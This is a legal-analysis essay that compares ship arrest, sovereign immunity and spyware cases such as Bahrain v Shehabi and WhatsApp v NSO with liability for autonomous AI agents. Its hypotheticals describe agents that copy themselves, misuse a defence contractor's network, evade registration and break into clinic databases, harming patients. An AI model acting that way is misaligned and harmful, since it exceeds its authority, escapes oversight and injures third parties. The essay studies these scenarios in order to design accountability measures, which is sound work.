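The outcome of *The China* (1868) depended on the theory. A British steamship leaving New York sank the brig *Kentucky* through the sole fault of the local pilot in charge, whom New York law had required the ship to take. He was not the owners' employee in any ordinary sense, so a claim against them personally would probably have failed. The Supreme Court still held the ship liable because the collision had created a lien on it.

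English judges moved the other way. By the 1890s Lord Watson was holding that a master could not create a lien for a debt the owner did not personally owe. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, went further in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd*, the ship had loaded munitions in Sweden for India when a fire broke out in one hold. The Indian government sued the shipowner in India over the part of the cargo that never arrived, then brought an action in rem in England for damage to the whole cargo.

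An English statute bars anyone who has won a judgment abroad from suing again on the same claim "between the same parties". If the ship was the defendant in England, the parties were different and India could continue its claim. According to Casemine's summary, one trial judge struck the claim out, a second held that the parties were different, and the Court of Appeal disagreed with him. In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn called the idea of a ship as defendant a fiction that was no longer useful. The owners were the real defendants from the time the claimant served the writ on the ship, so India lost.

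Lord Steyn's view fits most arrests, in which the owner appears and defends the claim. It explains less well why a buyer who owed nothing can lose a ship over its previous owner's collision. He avoided the difficulty by leaving maritime liens out of his analysis, and the Australian Federal Court later declined to follow him. The American theory also has a gap. Marshall's version depends on a crew to put the ship in motion, and even in *The China* someone on the bridge had been negligent. Neither case establishes that a ship is at fault when its software misreads a coaster's lights and no person was negligent.

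### Why a court cannot arrest a government ship

In *The Parlement Belge* (1880), the English Court of Appeal held that arresting a foreign sovereign's ship amounted to suing the sovereign. The ship, a mail steamer belonging to the King of the Belgians, had hit a tug at Dover. The court rejected the argument that an action in rem is against the ship alone, because the arrest would force the king to come to court or lose his property. One state's courts may not force that choice on another state's sovereign, so the ship was immune.

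Courts have since narrowed the rule to warships and the non-commercial government ships that UNCLOS also protects, so they can arrest a state-owned tanker that carries oil for sale. Government cargo that is not in commercial use gets similar protection. In *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024), a salvage company sued for a reward after raising 2,364 bars of silver from the SS *Tilawa*, which was sunk by enemy action in the Indian Ocean in 1942. The silver had belonged to the South African government, and the UK Supreme Court held that it was not in commercial use while it lay in the ship's hold. South Africa was therefore immune, although the salvage had benefited it.

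### Registers, false flags and flags of deceit

A claimant can arrest a ship without any help from its flag state, but a good register makes arrest more useful. It shows who owns the ship, so the claimant can check whether the same company has other ships that a court could arrest instead. It also shows which banks hold mortgages on the ship, and these banks often pay a claim to protect their loan. After a court sale, the buyer needs the old register to delete the ship so that a new one can accept it. The hull's IMO number stays the same through every change of name, owner and flag.

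*From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) reports that more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity is in open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and usually offer lower taxes and lighter rules. The paper does not treat this as a problem in itself, since Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected registries with few resources of their own. Private inspection companies check the ships, and the registry can expel bad ones.

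He is more worried about the shadow fleet, or "dark fleet", whose ageing tankers carry oil from Iran and Venezuela as well as Russia. The insurer Allianz puts it at about 600 ships, or 17 per cent of the world's tankers, with more than 50 incidents so far. Some of these ships fly false flags, where the registration or even the whole registry is fraudulent, and are therefore stateless. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho says any state may then enforce its laws against them, though lawyers disagree about whether the right to board a stateless ship includes a right to seize it.

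Other dark ships have valid papers from what the shipping journal Lloyd's List calls flags of deceit, states that knowingly shelter the fleet. Gabon let a company in the United Arab Emirates run its register from 2018, and by 2024 the register was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, but this had no visible effect on its business by the time he wrote. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, yet the country expected only NZ$66,000 a year from the whole register, which he says would barely cover the legal fees of one lawsuit.

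A court can arrest a tanker in port even if it flies a false flag. But dark ships usually stay out of foreign ports, where a court officer could reach them, and transfer their oil to other ships at sea. They are often poorly insured, and selling an old hull would cover little of the damage from a large oil spill. Arrest depends on the ship having to enter port, someone wanting it back and the ship being worth selling, and all three conditions are weaker for dark ships.

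Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes letting other states refuse to recognise a flag of deceit. The ship would keep its nationality, but its flag state could no longer insist on exclusive jurisdiction. The obstacle is the *Saiga (No 2)* judgment, in which ITLOS rejected Guinea's argument that it could refuse to recognise a tanker's flag because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent. He replies that the judges confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must defer to it. He also cites older practice, such as an 1826 British order to seize armed Greek merchant ships that Greece could not control.

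The distinction is reasonable, but the tribunal said that a state with evidence of poor control should report it to the flag state, and mentioned no further remedy. A navy that boarded a validly registered tanker on this theory would be taking a legal risk. He himself wants states to send reports and talk to the flag state first.

### An agent with no owner

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, uses ship arrest as a precedent for AI. Its example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. The agent keeps running for years after its owner dies, then does some damage, such as manipulating a market, and the victim can find nobody to sue.

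Leibo and colleagues propose making such an agent a legal person, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status, and so has the Whanganui River in New Zealand since 2017, which the law recognises as an ancestor of the local Māori people. In their view, lawmakers can grant some of the rights and duties of a legal person without the others, so an agent could have a duty to pay for damage without having the right to vote or being recognised as conscious. A court could then seize its funds or "arrest" its core software.

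Their reason is the same as Story's, that victims need something within reach. But courts can seize a thing without making it a legal person. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that ships are property and have no legal personality, and English law has dropped even the fiction that they do. American courts already hear actions in rem against digital assets. In 2020 the US government brought one against about 69,370 bitcoins linked to the online drug market Silk Road, without anyone having to decide whether a bitcoin could itself be a defendant. The government got the coins because an unnamed hacker who held the keys signed them over.

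When an agent's owner dies, the agent passes to the owner's heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. The heirs may never have heard of the agent, but they can be identified by law. An agent whose controller hides behind anonymous companies is a harder case, and Leibo and colleagues expect such agents to become common.

They consider a simpler rule, that every agent must have a human or corporate sponsor, and reject it because sponsors die, disappear or conceal themselves. Yet their own scheme relies on the companies that provide AI models to check each agent's credentials and refuse to serve one that has lost its registration. Those companies could also refuse an agent whose sponsor has gone. If an agent runs on a model that anyone may download, the companies can't refuse it, and neither a sponsor rule nor making the agent a legal person will bring it under control.

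Ship arrest works mainly by putting pressure on someone who wants the ship back. If an AI agent has no owner, nobody appears in court, offers security or pays to have it released. The victim can recover only what the court finds in the agent's possession, which may be very little.

### A $20 million ship and an agent with $500

Suppose a ship worth $20 million and an AI agent with $500 in its account each cause $8 million of damage. (The shipowner's right to cap its liability is left aside here.)

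The shipowner will probably pay, because if the ship earns $15,000 a day, two weeks under arrest cost $210,000, and a letter from the insurer ends the delay. If the owner does not appear in court, the court sells the ship, perhaps for only $14 million because buyers expect a bargain at a forced sale. After $500,000 in costs and $500,000 in crew wages, the victim receives the full $8 million. The bank that holds the mortgage gets the remaining $5 million, so a bank that is owed more has good reason to settle the claim before the sale.

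From the agent, the victim receives $500, or one sixteen-thousandth of the loss.

| | Ship | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage caused** | $8 million | $8 million |
| **What a court can seize** | A hull worth $20 million | $500 |
| **Where it is** | In one port | On rented computers, possibly in several countries |
| **Cost of a replacement** | About $20 million | Close to nothing |
| **Victim receives after a forced sale** | $8 million | $500 |

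Selling the software would hardly help. An agent usually consists of an AI model, some instructions, a record of its past work and passwords to other services. The model often belongs to a company that did nothing wrong, or is free to download, so nobody would bid much for a copy. The record and the passwords could be worth something, but a court might be reluctant to auction access to other people's accounts.

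Arresting an AI agent would not reliably stop it either. Unlike a ship, an agent can have copies running in several places at once, so shutting down one leaves the others running. The operator can also start a new copy under a new name within minutes, whereas a shipowner who loses a ship has to buy another.

Ship arrest would be a closer comparison for an agent with a large trading account. If the agent held $20 million with a regulated broker, a court could freeze the account, and whoever stood to lose the money would have a strong reason to appear in court. Most of the useful parts of ship arrest would carry over, because the court could seize valuable property within its reach.

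### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the question of which agent did the damage. In its opening story, a user lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults programs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can say whether the rest count as one agent or dozens.

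Their answer is the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would require its owners to disclose who they are. One AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited passes to other programs, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything done with the key or a valid pass would count as the company's act, and the company could not argue that a subordinate program had exceeded its instructions. A court would only need to know whose key signed the transaction, so it would no longer have to count agents.

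A national register would store the matching public keys, so a bank could check an agent's authority in a fraction of a second. Arbel and colleagues doubt that all operators would join voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration beforehand, some agents will lie about their identity, and some of their customers prefer not to know it. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that deal with the public to register and businesses to check them, and might make a business that failed to check share the liability.

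The A-corp resembles the one-ship company. Shipowners often put each ship in a separate company with no other assets, so that a disaster with one ship does not put the rest of the fleet at risk. This is tolerable for victims because the company at least owns a ship, whereas an A-corp with $500 has no comparable asset. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners would normally lose only what they put in, partly because it would encourage people to register. They add that courts could make owners pay if they had given the company too little money, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves, and that lawmakers could remove the protection if it worked badly.

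Much then depends on what counts as too little money. A business can refuse to deal with an A-corp that has too little, but a stranger injured by one has no such choice. Courts are slow and unpredictable in deciding when to hold a company's owners liable for its debts, so requiring a minimum amount of money for risky activities would protect strangers better than a court's decision after an injury.

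Arbel and colleagues also want the threat of losing money to restrain the AI itself. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, so it should avoid behaviour that risks losing either. It doesn't have to feel fear, only to take such losses into account when it plans. A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the expected gain. If an agent could gain $10,000 by breaking a rule and had an even chance of being caught, it would need to have more than $20,000 at stake, so an agent that calculated this way with only $500 in its account would break the rule.

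Their account of copying is more persuasive. A copy would not get its own bank balance, so the original would have to share its funds, and a copy that escaped without registration would struggle to buy computing power from anyone who checked credentials. Sellers of computing power are the closest thing an agent has to a port it must visit to keep working, though this may change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research published by Anthropic in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy that could run on stolen or borrowed machines would not need an account.

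### Registration without personhood

Blycha and colleagues would register agents as legal objects without legal personality, each tied to one or more identified people or companies. The registration would record who answers for the agent and let them withdraw its authority. This is closer to how ship registration works than Leibo and colleagues' plan, because a ship register links a piece of property to a responsible owner and state.

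Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also describes registering a "legal-governance object", but in three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives legal protections as a reward for joining. Full registration requires a contract that sets out how to settle disputes and a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay a sum if the agent causes a loss. Software on a blockchain would hold the bond and could release it automatically. Werbach expects that insurers could use the records to set prices, and thinks the system could then grow without government mandates.

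Werbach disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about whether voluntary registration is enough. His incentives should work for a company that wants customers to trust its agents, but they offer little to an operator that expects to cause harm and leave. The people harmed by such an operator most need the register. If the middle tier's protections include limited liability, an operator could also cap what it owes before posting any bond. Offering limited liability only to operators that have posted a bond would be safer.

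### Bonds, insurance and accounts

The proposers know that an agent may have no money, and their main reply is to require someone to put money aside before it starts work. Leibo and colleagues call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. (Roman law was less generous to those who put a slave in charge of a ship or shop, who answered in full for the contracts made in running it. That rule seems a better model for a company that sets an agent to work in its own business.)

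A bond covering the $8 million loss would cost $80,000 a year at an annual fee of 1 per cent, which is reasonable for an agent that manages a factory but far too much for one that books train tickets. The size of the bond would have to depend on what the agent is able to do, and an agent that can send emails and run code can do much more than book tickets.

Insurance spreads the cost. If one agent in 10,000 causes an $8 million loss each year, the average cost is $800 per agent, before the insurer's expenses and profit. An agent that owns $500 could not pay that, but a business could. The calculation assumes that agents fail separately, as ships mostly do. But thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its faults. If one flaw caused 100 such losses at once, they would total $800 million, equal to a hundred years of premiums from all 10,000 agents.

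Shipping law also has a better model for AI agents than arrest. Under the main convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or similar security, and victims may sue the insurer directly, without having to catch the ship or find the owner. A similar rule for high-risk agents would let victims recover money even when an agent's account is empty, without making the agent a legal person. Someone would still have to check that the insurer exists and can pay, and the dark fleet's paperwork often fails that check.

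The proposers would deal with copying by tying each agent's identity to something its operator cannot easily replace. Leibo and colleagues compare an operator who restarts a punished agent under a new name to a businessman who closes an indebted company and opens an identical one the next day. They suggest non-transferable identifiers, deposits that the agent forfeits for misconduct, and a probation period for new agents from an operator with a bad record. In one version, a new agent would inherit the reputation of the agent that created it, and its supervisors could lose some of their own permissions if it did harm.

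These measures work if the register shows who the operator is. Requiring a deposit makes each new identity cost money, and requiring a link to a verified bank account makes it hard for one operator to register under many names. Criminals can still buy or steal verified accounts, as money launderers do now. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might sell their identities to agents, so they want to make credentials impossible to transfer. But a rule against transferring a credential cannot stop its owner from letting someone else use it.

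### Flags of convenience for agents

Singapore has one of the world's largest ship registries and is now considering one for AI agents. On 4 November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry where others could check an agent's identity and what it is authorized to do. CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026) reported her argument that people can no longer treat agents as machines that humans operate. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but promised only to assess whether a national registry "may eventually be needed".

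Singapore's government has smaller projects under way. The central bank is developing a system with banks and AI companies that would verify an agent's authority before a payment goes through and keep a record of it. Another agency is testing whether the system that turns website names into addresses could also identify agents. A registry covering only the government's own staff will record which agents public bodies use and which officers are responsible for them. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) described that plan in June.

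Agents work across borders, so a national registry would soon have to deal with agents registered elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, as they already recognise foreign companies. The history of ship registration shows how this could go wrong, because a registry earns its fee when it accepts an agent, even if the damage happens in another country. Moving a ship to a new flag takes paperwork and inspections, while an operator could re-register an agent in seconds in whichever country has the weakest requirements.

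Refusing to recognise a bad registry would be easier with AI agents than with ships. A navy that boards a validly registered tanker may be breaking UNCLOS, but no treaty obliges a bank or a cloud company to accept credentials from a registry it distrusts. Singapore could tell its banks to turn away agents from any registry that does not verify owners, and perhaps require a bond held in Singapore, where its courts could reach it.

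Lau told parliament that agents "cannot answer for us" and that someone must always stand behind them. For most victims, knowing who that is would be more useful than the right to arrest the agent. The person or company responsible may have a house, other income or an insurer, and an ordinary lawsuit can reach those even when the agent's account holds only $500.

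## State immunity when software acts in another country

A lawsuit over software used by a foreign government may end before any judge looks at the evidence, because one state's courts generally may not try another state. American and British courts have already considered this rule in cases about government spyware that broke into computers on their territory while its operators were abroad. In 2017 an American court dismissed a case against Ethiopia, but in 2026 Britain's highest court allowed a case against Bahrain involving the same program to go ahead.

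### A computer in Maryland

Kidane, a pseudonym, is an Ethiopian-born American citizen who received asylum in the early 1990s. In late 2012 or early 2013, at home in Maryland, he opened an email attachment that an acquaintance had forwarded. He alleges that the email came from Ethiopia's government and that the attachment installed FinSpy, a surveillance program sold only to governments. The program recorded what he and his family did on the computer and reported to a server in Ethiopia.

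Kidane sued Ethiopia under the federal Wiretap Act and for intrusion upon seclusion, a privacy tort (civil wrong) under Maryland law. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes foreign states immune unless one of its exceptions applies. He relied on the exception for non-commercial torts, which covers injury or loss "occurring in the United States" and caused by a foreign state's tortious act.

The judges assumed that Kidane's allegations were true and still ruled against him. In *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that "the entire tort" must occur in the United States, including the act that sets the injury in motion. Intrusion upon seclusion must be intentional, and both the intent to spy on Kidane and the programming occurred abroad. The infection also began abroad, although it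 was completed in Maryland when he opened the attachment.

In an earlier case, a man who said he had been injected with hepatitis C in a Cuban prison argued that a new wrong occurred each time the virus multiplied in his body in the United States. The court disagreed, but added that a package of anthrax or a bomb sent from abroad would be different, because the harm would happen entirely on American soil. Kidane compared his infected email to that package. Henderson replied that the remark about anthrax was not binding, but she did not explain how a mailed bomb differs from an emailed program. In both cases the sender forms the intention and sends the item while abroad, so on her reasoning the bomb's victims probably could not sue either.

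She distinguished two cases in which American courts had allowed claims over assassinations. In one, gunmen killed a man in California, allegedly on the orders of a Taiwanese admiral. In the other, Chilean agents planted a car bomb in Washington. In both cases the killers committed a complete tort on American soil, whereas no agent of Ethiopia did anything in person in Maryland.

EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented Kidane, said the ruling would also protect a government that hacked a car or a pacemaker, or launched a drone strike, if it planned the attack abroad. EFF had reason to describe the ruling broadly because it had lost the case, but little in Henderson's reasoning contradicts its reading.

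### Two computers in Britain

Saeed Shehabi, a journalist and a leader of the Bahraini opposition, has lived in Britain since 1973. Moosa Mohammed, a photographer and activist, arrived in 2006. They allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from around September 2011 and controlled it through a server in Bahrain. They say that discovering this in 2014 caused them psychiatric injury. Bahrain denies the allegations, but the courts assumed they were true when deciding whether Bahrain was immune.

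Section 5 of Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 removes a state's immunity from claims for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". In a hacking case, Bahrain argued that its operators had acted in Bahrain. It lost in the High Court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in 2024, where Lord Justice Males compared hacking a computer to burglars breaking in and emptying a safe.

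In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, three of the five Supreme Court judges, Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler (2026), dismissed Bahrain's final appeal on 27 July 2026. They reasoned that section 5 requires only "an act" in Britain that helped to cause the injury, so other causes can lie abroad. They also held that the person responsible need not be in Britain, because an act can be done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means".

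The majority relied mainly on a difference between the Act and the European Convention on State Immunity, which Britain ratified after passing the Act. The Convention removes immunity only if the person who caused the injury was in the country at the time. The Act has no such condition, and the majority concluded that Parliament had left it out on purpose. The claimants had listed ten kinds of act on their computers, such as overwriting part of the hard disk, recording keystrokes and switching on microphones.

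The majority also pointed out that, on Bahrain's argument, a state would be immune if an official abroad used a drone to murder someone in Britain. Bahrain accepted that the state would have no immunity if its agents committed the same murder in person.

### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts largely agreed about where the hacking took place. Henderson found that at least part of the wrong happened abroad, and Males found that Bahrain's agents acted both in Britain and abroad. But American law required the whole wrong to happen in the United States, while British law required only one contributing act in Britain.

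The British majority attributed this to the wording of the statutes, since the American exception refers to "the tortious act" and the British one to "an act". But the American wording did not force the result in Henderson. The words "occurring in the United States" most naturally describe the injury. Judges extended them to the whole wrong, partly because the statute's history showed that Congress had mainly been thinking of traffic accidents.

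Lord Leggatt, one of the two dissenting judges, disagreed about where the hacking took place. In his view, people can act only where they are. If someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, the shooting takes place in Scotland and only the injury is in England. He reasoned that Bahrain's operators likewise acted in Bahrain, where they typed their commands, and that everything that happened on the claimants' computers was an effect of those acts.

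Lord Leggatt, dissenting, argued that the majority had no workable way to separate an act from its effects. By the end of the hearing, the claimants' lawyer argued that someone who posts poisoned chocolates from abroad acts in the country where they arrive. Lord Leggatt also thought it very unlikely that Parliament had meant to breach the treaty that the Act was supposed to let Britain ratify. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the other dissenter, Lord Burrows, gave ten reasons for reading the Act consistently with the treaty.

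Earlier English cases, which were not about immunity, differ on where a remote act takes place. One court held that a man in Hong Kong who sent fraudulent telexes to New York banks had committed the theft in Hong Kong. Another held that a hacker in St Petersburg had stolen money in New Jersey, where the bank's computer was.

Lord Leggatt may be right about what Parliament had in mind in 1978, but his comparison of spyware to a rifle is a poor one, because a bullet does nothing after it lands. FinSpy operated in Britain for about three years. The majority imagined a foreign official hiring someone in Britain to film the two men and send back the pictures, which would plainly involve acts in Britain, and FinSpy did much the same work. An AI agent that spends days inside a British network, deciding which files to open, is even closer to the hired watcher. Lord Leggatt could answer that the watcher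 is a person and the agent is not, so the disagreement is about whether the law should treat what a machine does in a place as an act in that place. The majority's view that it should seems better, because otherwise a state could keep its immunity by replacing its human agents with machines.

In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that when British agencies intercepted the communications of people abroad, the interference took place in Britain. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, find this hard to reconcile with the Bahrain case. The two rulings are consistent if surveillance happens both where the operator is and where the target is, as Males held.

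### Why software is harder to give back than a boat

The immunity that matters for software is immunity from lawsuits, not from seizure. Seizing an uncrewed vessel deprives the state of it, as when China took the American glider in 2016 and the United States was without it until China gave it back. Spyware is stored on the victim's disk, so Shehabi can delete it or have an expert analyze it, and Bahrain still has the original.

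The state also cannot reliably return files it has taken. If Iran hands back a Saildrone, the US Navy can see that the cameras are missing, but if Bahrain promised to return Shehabi's files, he would have no way to check that it had kept no copies.

The ruling on Bahrain also affects uncrewed boats. If a foreign navy, working from its headquarters abroad, steered an uncrewed boat into a ferry at Dover, the majority's reasoning would let injured passengers sue the state, while Lord Leggatt's would leave the state immune for a military operation.

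Crewed warships come under a different rule because section 16 of the Act excludes anything that a foreign state's armed forces do while present in the United Kingdom. The common law covers those cases and gives immunity for military activities. If the crew operates a vessel from abroad, they are arguably not present, so section 5 would apply. A navy could then have less protection for an uncrewed vessel than for a crewed one, unless the courts treat the vessel itself as part of the armed forces.

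### The supplier cannot borrow its customers' immunity

In 2019 WhatsApp and its owner, Facebook, sued the Israeli company NSO Group in California for sending its phone spyware, Pegasus, through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it had been working for foreign governments, which it did not name, and should share their immunity. American judges had long granted a similar immunity to individual officials who act for a foreign state.

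The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, in an opinion by Judge Forrest (2021). It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act contains all the rules on the immunity of companies and other organisations. A company outside the Act's definition of a foreign state therefore has no immunity, as UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit* explains. Its author had filed a brief supporting WhatsApp. The court found "no indication" that the Supreme Court had meant to extend officials' immunity to companies, according to Law Street Media's *WhatsApp Secures Appellate Win Against NSO Group in Phone Hacking Case*. NSO Group (2022) asked the Supreme Court whether a private agent of a foreign government could ever claim such immunity, and the Court declined to hear the case.

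The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to CyberInsider's *US court blocks spyware vendor NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Hamilton considered the punitive award disproportionate. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that in October she cut it to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, exactly ten times the compensation. Punitive damages therefore fell from about 376 times the compensation to nine times.

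NSO appealed, and in August 2026 it was still challenging the contract claim, the ban and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

A supplier without immunity can still have other defences, and people whose phones the spyware infected have had less success than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 a court in the same district dismissed, for the second time, a suit against NSO by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

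The Ninth Circuit based its rule on one American statute, and other countries may decide differently who is entitled to immunity. A 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity, which is not yet in force, counts an organisation as part of the state when it is entitled to exercise sovereign authority and is doing so. A private company with a legal mandate to carry out surveillance might qualify.

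### An AI agent run by a ministry, a contractor or a tolerated company

Suppose a ministry tells an AI agent to find out what a group of exiles is planning. The agent breaks into the records of two clinics that nobody at the ministry chose, one in London and one in Baltimore. Each clinic treats one of the exiles. The agent corrupts part of each database, and at each clinic another patient receives the wrong drug and is badly hurt.

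If the ministry ran the agent itself, the state is responsible under Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility, because a ministry is a state organ. The London patient can probably overcome the state's immunity, since she suffered personal injury and the agent acted by automated means on a computer in Britain. But harassment, the claim that Shehabi and Mohammed brought, has to be deliberate, and the ministry did not know that she existed, so she would have to rely on negligence or something like it. The ministry could argue that the agent's own choice of target broke the link between its order and her injury, but that argument is weak if the ministry gave the agent hacking tools and a goal that it could best reach by breaking into somebody's records.

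The clinic itself would probably lose, because section 5 covers damage to tangible property and a corrupted database is probably not tangible. Lord Leggatt pointed out that, oddly, a state could cause enormous financial damage in Britain by hacking and stay immune, but could be sued if the same hacking caused one person psychiatric injury. The majority did not dispute that financial loss alone falls outside the section.

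In Baltimore, Henderson's rule would probably protect the state, because the rule requires the whole wrong to be local and the ministry gave its order abroad. An AI agent running on rented American servers would raise a new argument against immunity, since it may have chosen the clinic and written the code for the break-in on American soil, whereas the programming in Kidane's case took place abroad. But the original instruction would still have come from abroad.

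If a private contractor ran the agent on the ministry's instructions, the break-in is still the state's act under Article 8. The London patient could still sue the state, because the majority's test includes acts attributable to a state's agent. Using a contractor makes more difference in Baltimore, because the patient there could sue the contractor, which has no immunity, though she would need to show that an American court had authority over a foreign company. The government could protect the contractor by buying more than half of its shares, because the American statute treats most majority-owned companies as part of the foreign state. Like a state, the company could still lose that immunity in a claim based on its commercial activities.

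If the state merely tolerates a company, the company's conduct is not the state's. The state may have broken international law by knowingly letting the company attack other countries from its territory. But that failure took place on the state's own territory, so it was not an "omission in the United Kingdom", and the London patient could not use it to sue the state. She could sue the company if she could find it and its assets, but a government that tolerates such a company is unlikely to help her collect.

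| Who runs the agent | State responsible for the break-in? | London patient can sue the state? | Baltimore patient can sue the state? | Company can claim immunity in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministry** | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No company involved |
| **Private contractor under instructions** | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| **Tolerated company** | No, but perhaps for failing to stop it | No | No | No |

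### Three levels of attribution

All of this assumes that the patient can prove who was behind the agent. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 paper on autonomous cyber weapons, divide that question into three levels:

1. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system carried out the operation, using several independent pieces of forensic evidence.
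2. Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system, using a record of the authorisation.
3. Command attribution asks whether the commander who authorised the system knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use.

They apply the levels to known operations. They regard the technical level as resolved for NotPetya, destructive software that spread to 65 countries in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. A 2020 American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers pointed to reused code and shared infrastructure, but no public record shows who authorised the software to spread beyond Ukraine. The technical evidence is also strong for Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but again no authorisation has come to light.

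Malik and colleagues rightly rely on Article 4, not Article 8, when a military cyber command uses an autonomous system. But they define the technical level as evidence that a system "under S's effective control" carried out the operation, where S is the state. Effective control is the Article 8 test, which they reject for state organs, and using it would favour the state that supervised its agent least.

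The second level requires more than international law does. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs even if no one can name the unit or produce a signed order. Circumstantial evidence can be enough, as it was in the *Corfu Channel* case. If a missing authorisation record counted against attribution, a government could avoid responsibility by keeping the record secret. The record would still be very useful, because it could show what the operators had told the agent to do.

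The third level uses a test that Malik and colleagues take from the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which applies it to commanders whose subordinates commit crimes such as war crimes. Hacking a dissident's computer is not normally one of those crimes, and an AI agent is not a subordinate who can commit one. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to convict a superior merely because he had known of some risk, and that a commander may know what an agent can do without any warning of what it is about to do. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but it is uncertain whether general knowledge of the agent's abilities would be enough. For a claim by one state against another, the third level is usually unnecessary.

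The technical level therefore matters most for state responsibility, and AI agents may make it harder to prove. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of international law on cyber operations, to show that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough evidence. If an agent writes new code for each target, investigators would find fewer of the repeated fragments that helped them trace NotPetya. If thousands of customers use the same AI model, recognising its style would reveal little about who operated the agent, just as the maker's name on a sea drone's hull reveals little about who operated the drone.

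Even a large technology company can struggle to prove its case. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the ban. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that the company linked to NSO, but WhatsApp withheld details of its methods because it feared they would help spyware makers. In October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing, and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting it (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for similar reasons. A state that uses secret intelligence to attribute an attack faces the same choice between protecting its methods and giving a court enough evidence.

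### When a state is responsible but its victim cannot sue

State responsibility is mainly a matter between governments. Even a victim with complete proof may depend on her own government to take up the claim, and it can refuse for the sake of good relations. Proof does not remove a state's immunity in foreign courts either. Italian courts allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany, which accepted responsibility for the crimes, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had breached Germany's immunity by letting the cases proceed.

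Malik and colleagues want governments to notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. Their proposals would not help victims to sue, and they do not claim otherwise. Of the six national bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice now. A notice could create the authorisation record that the second level needs, but it would go in secret to the attacking state's own legislators.

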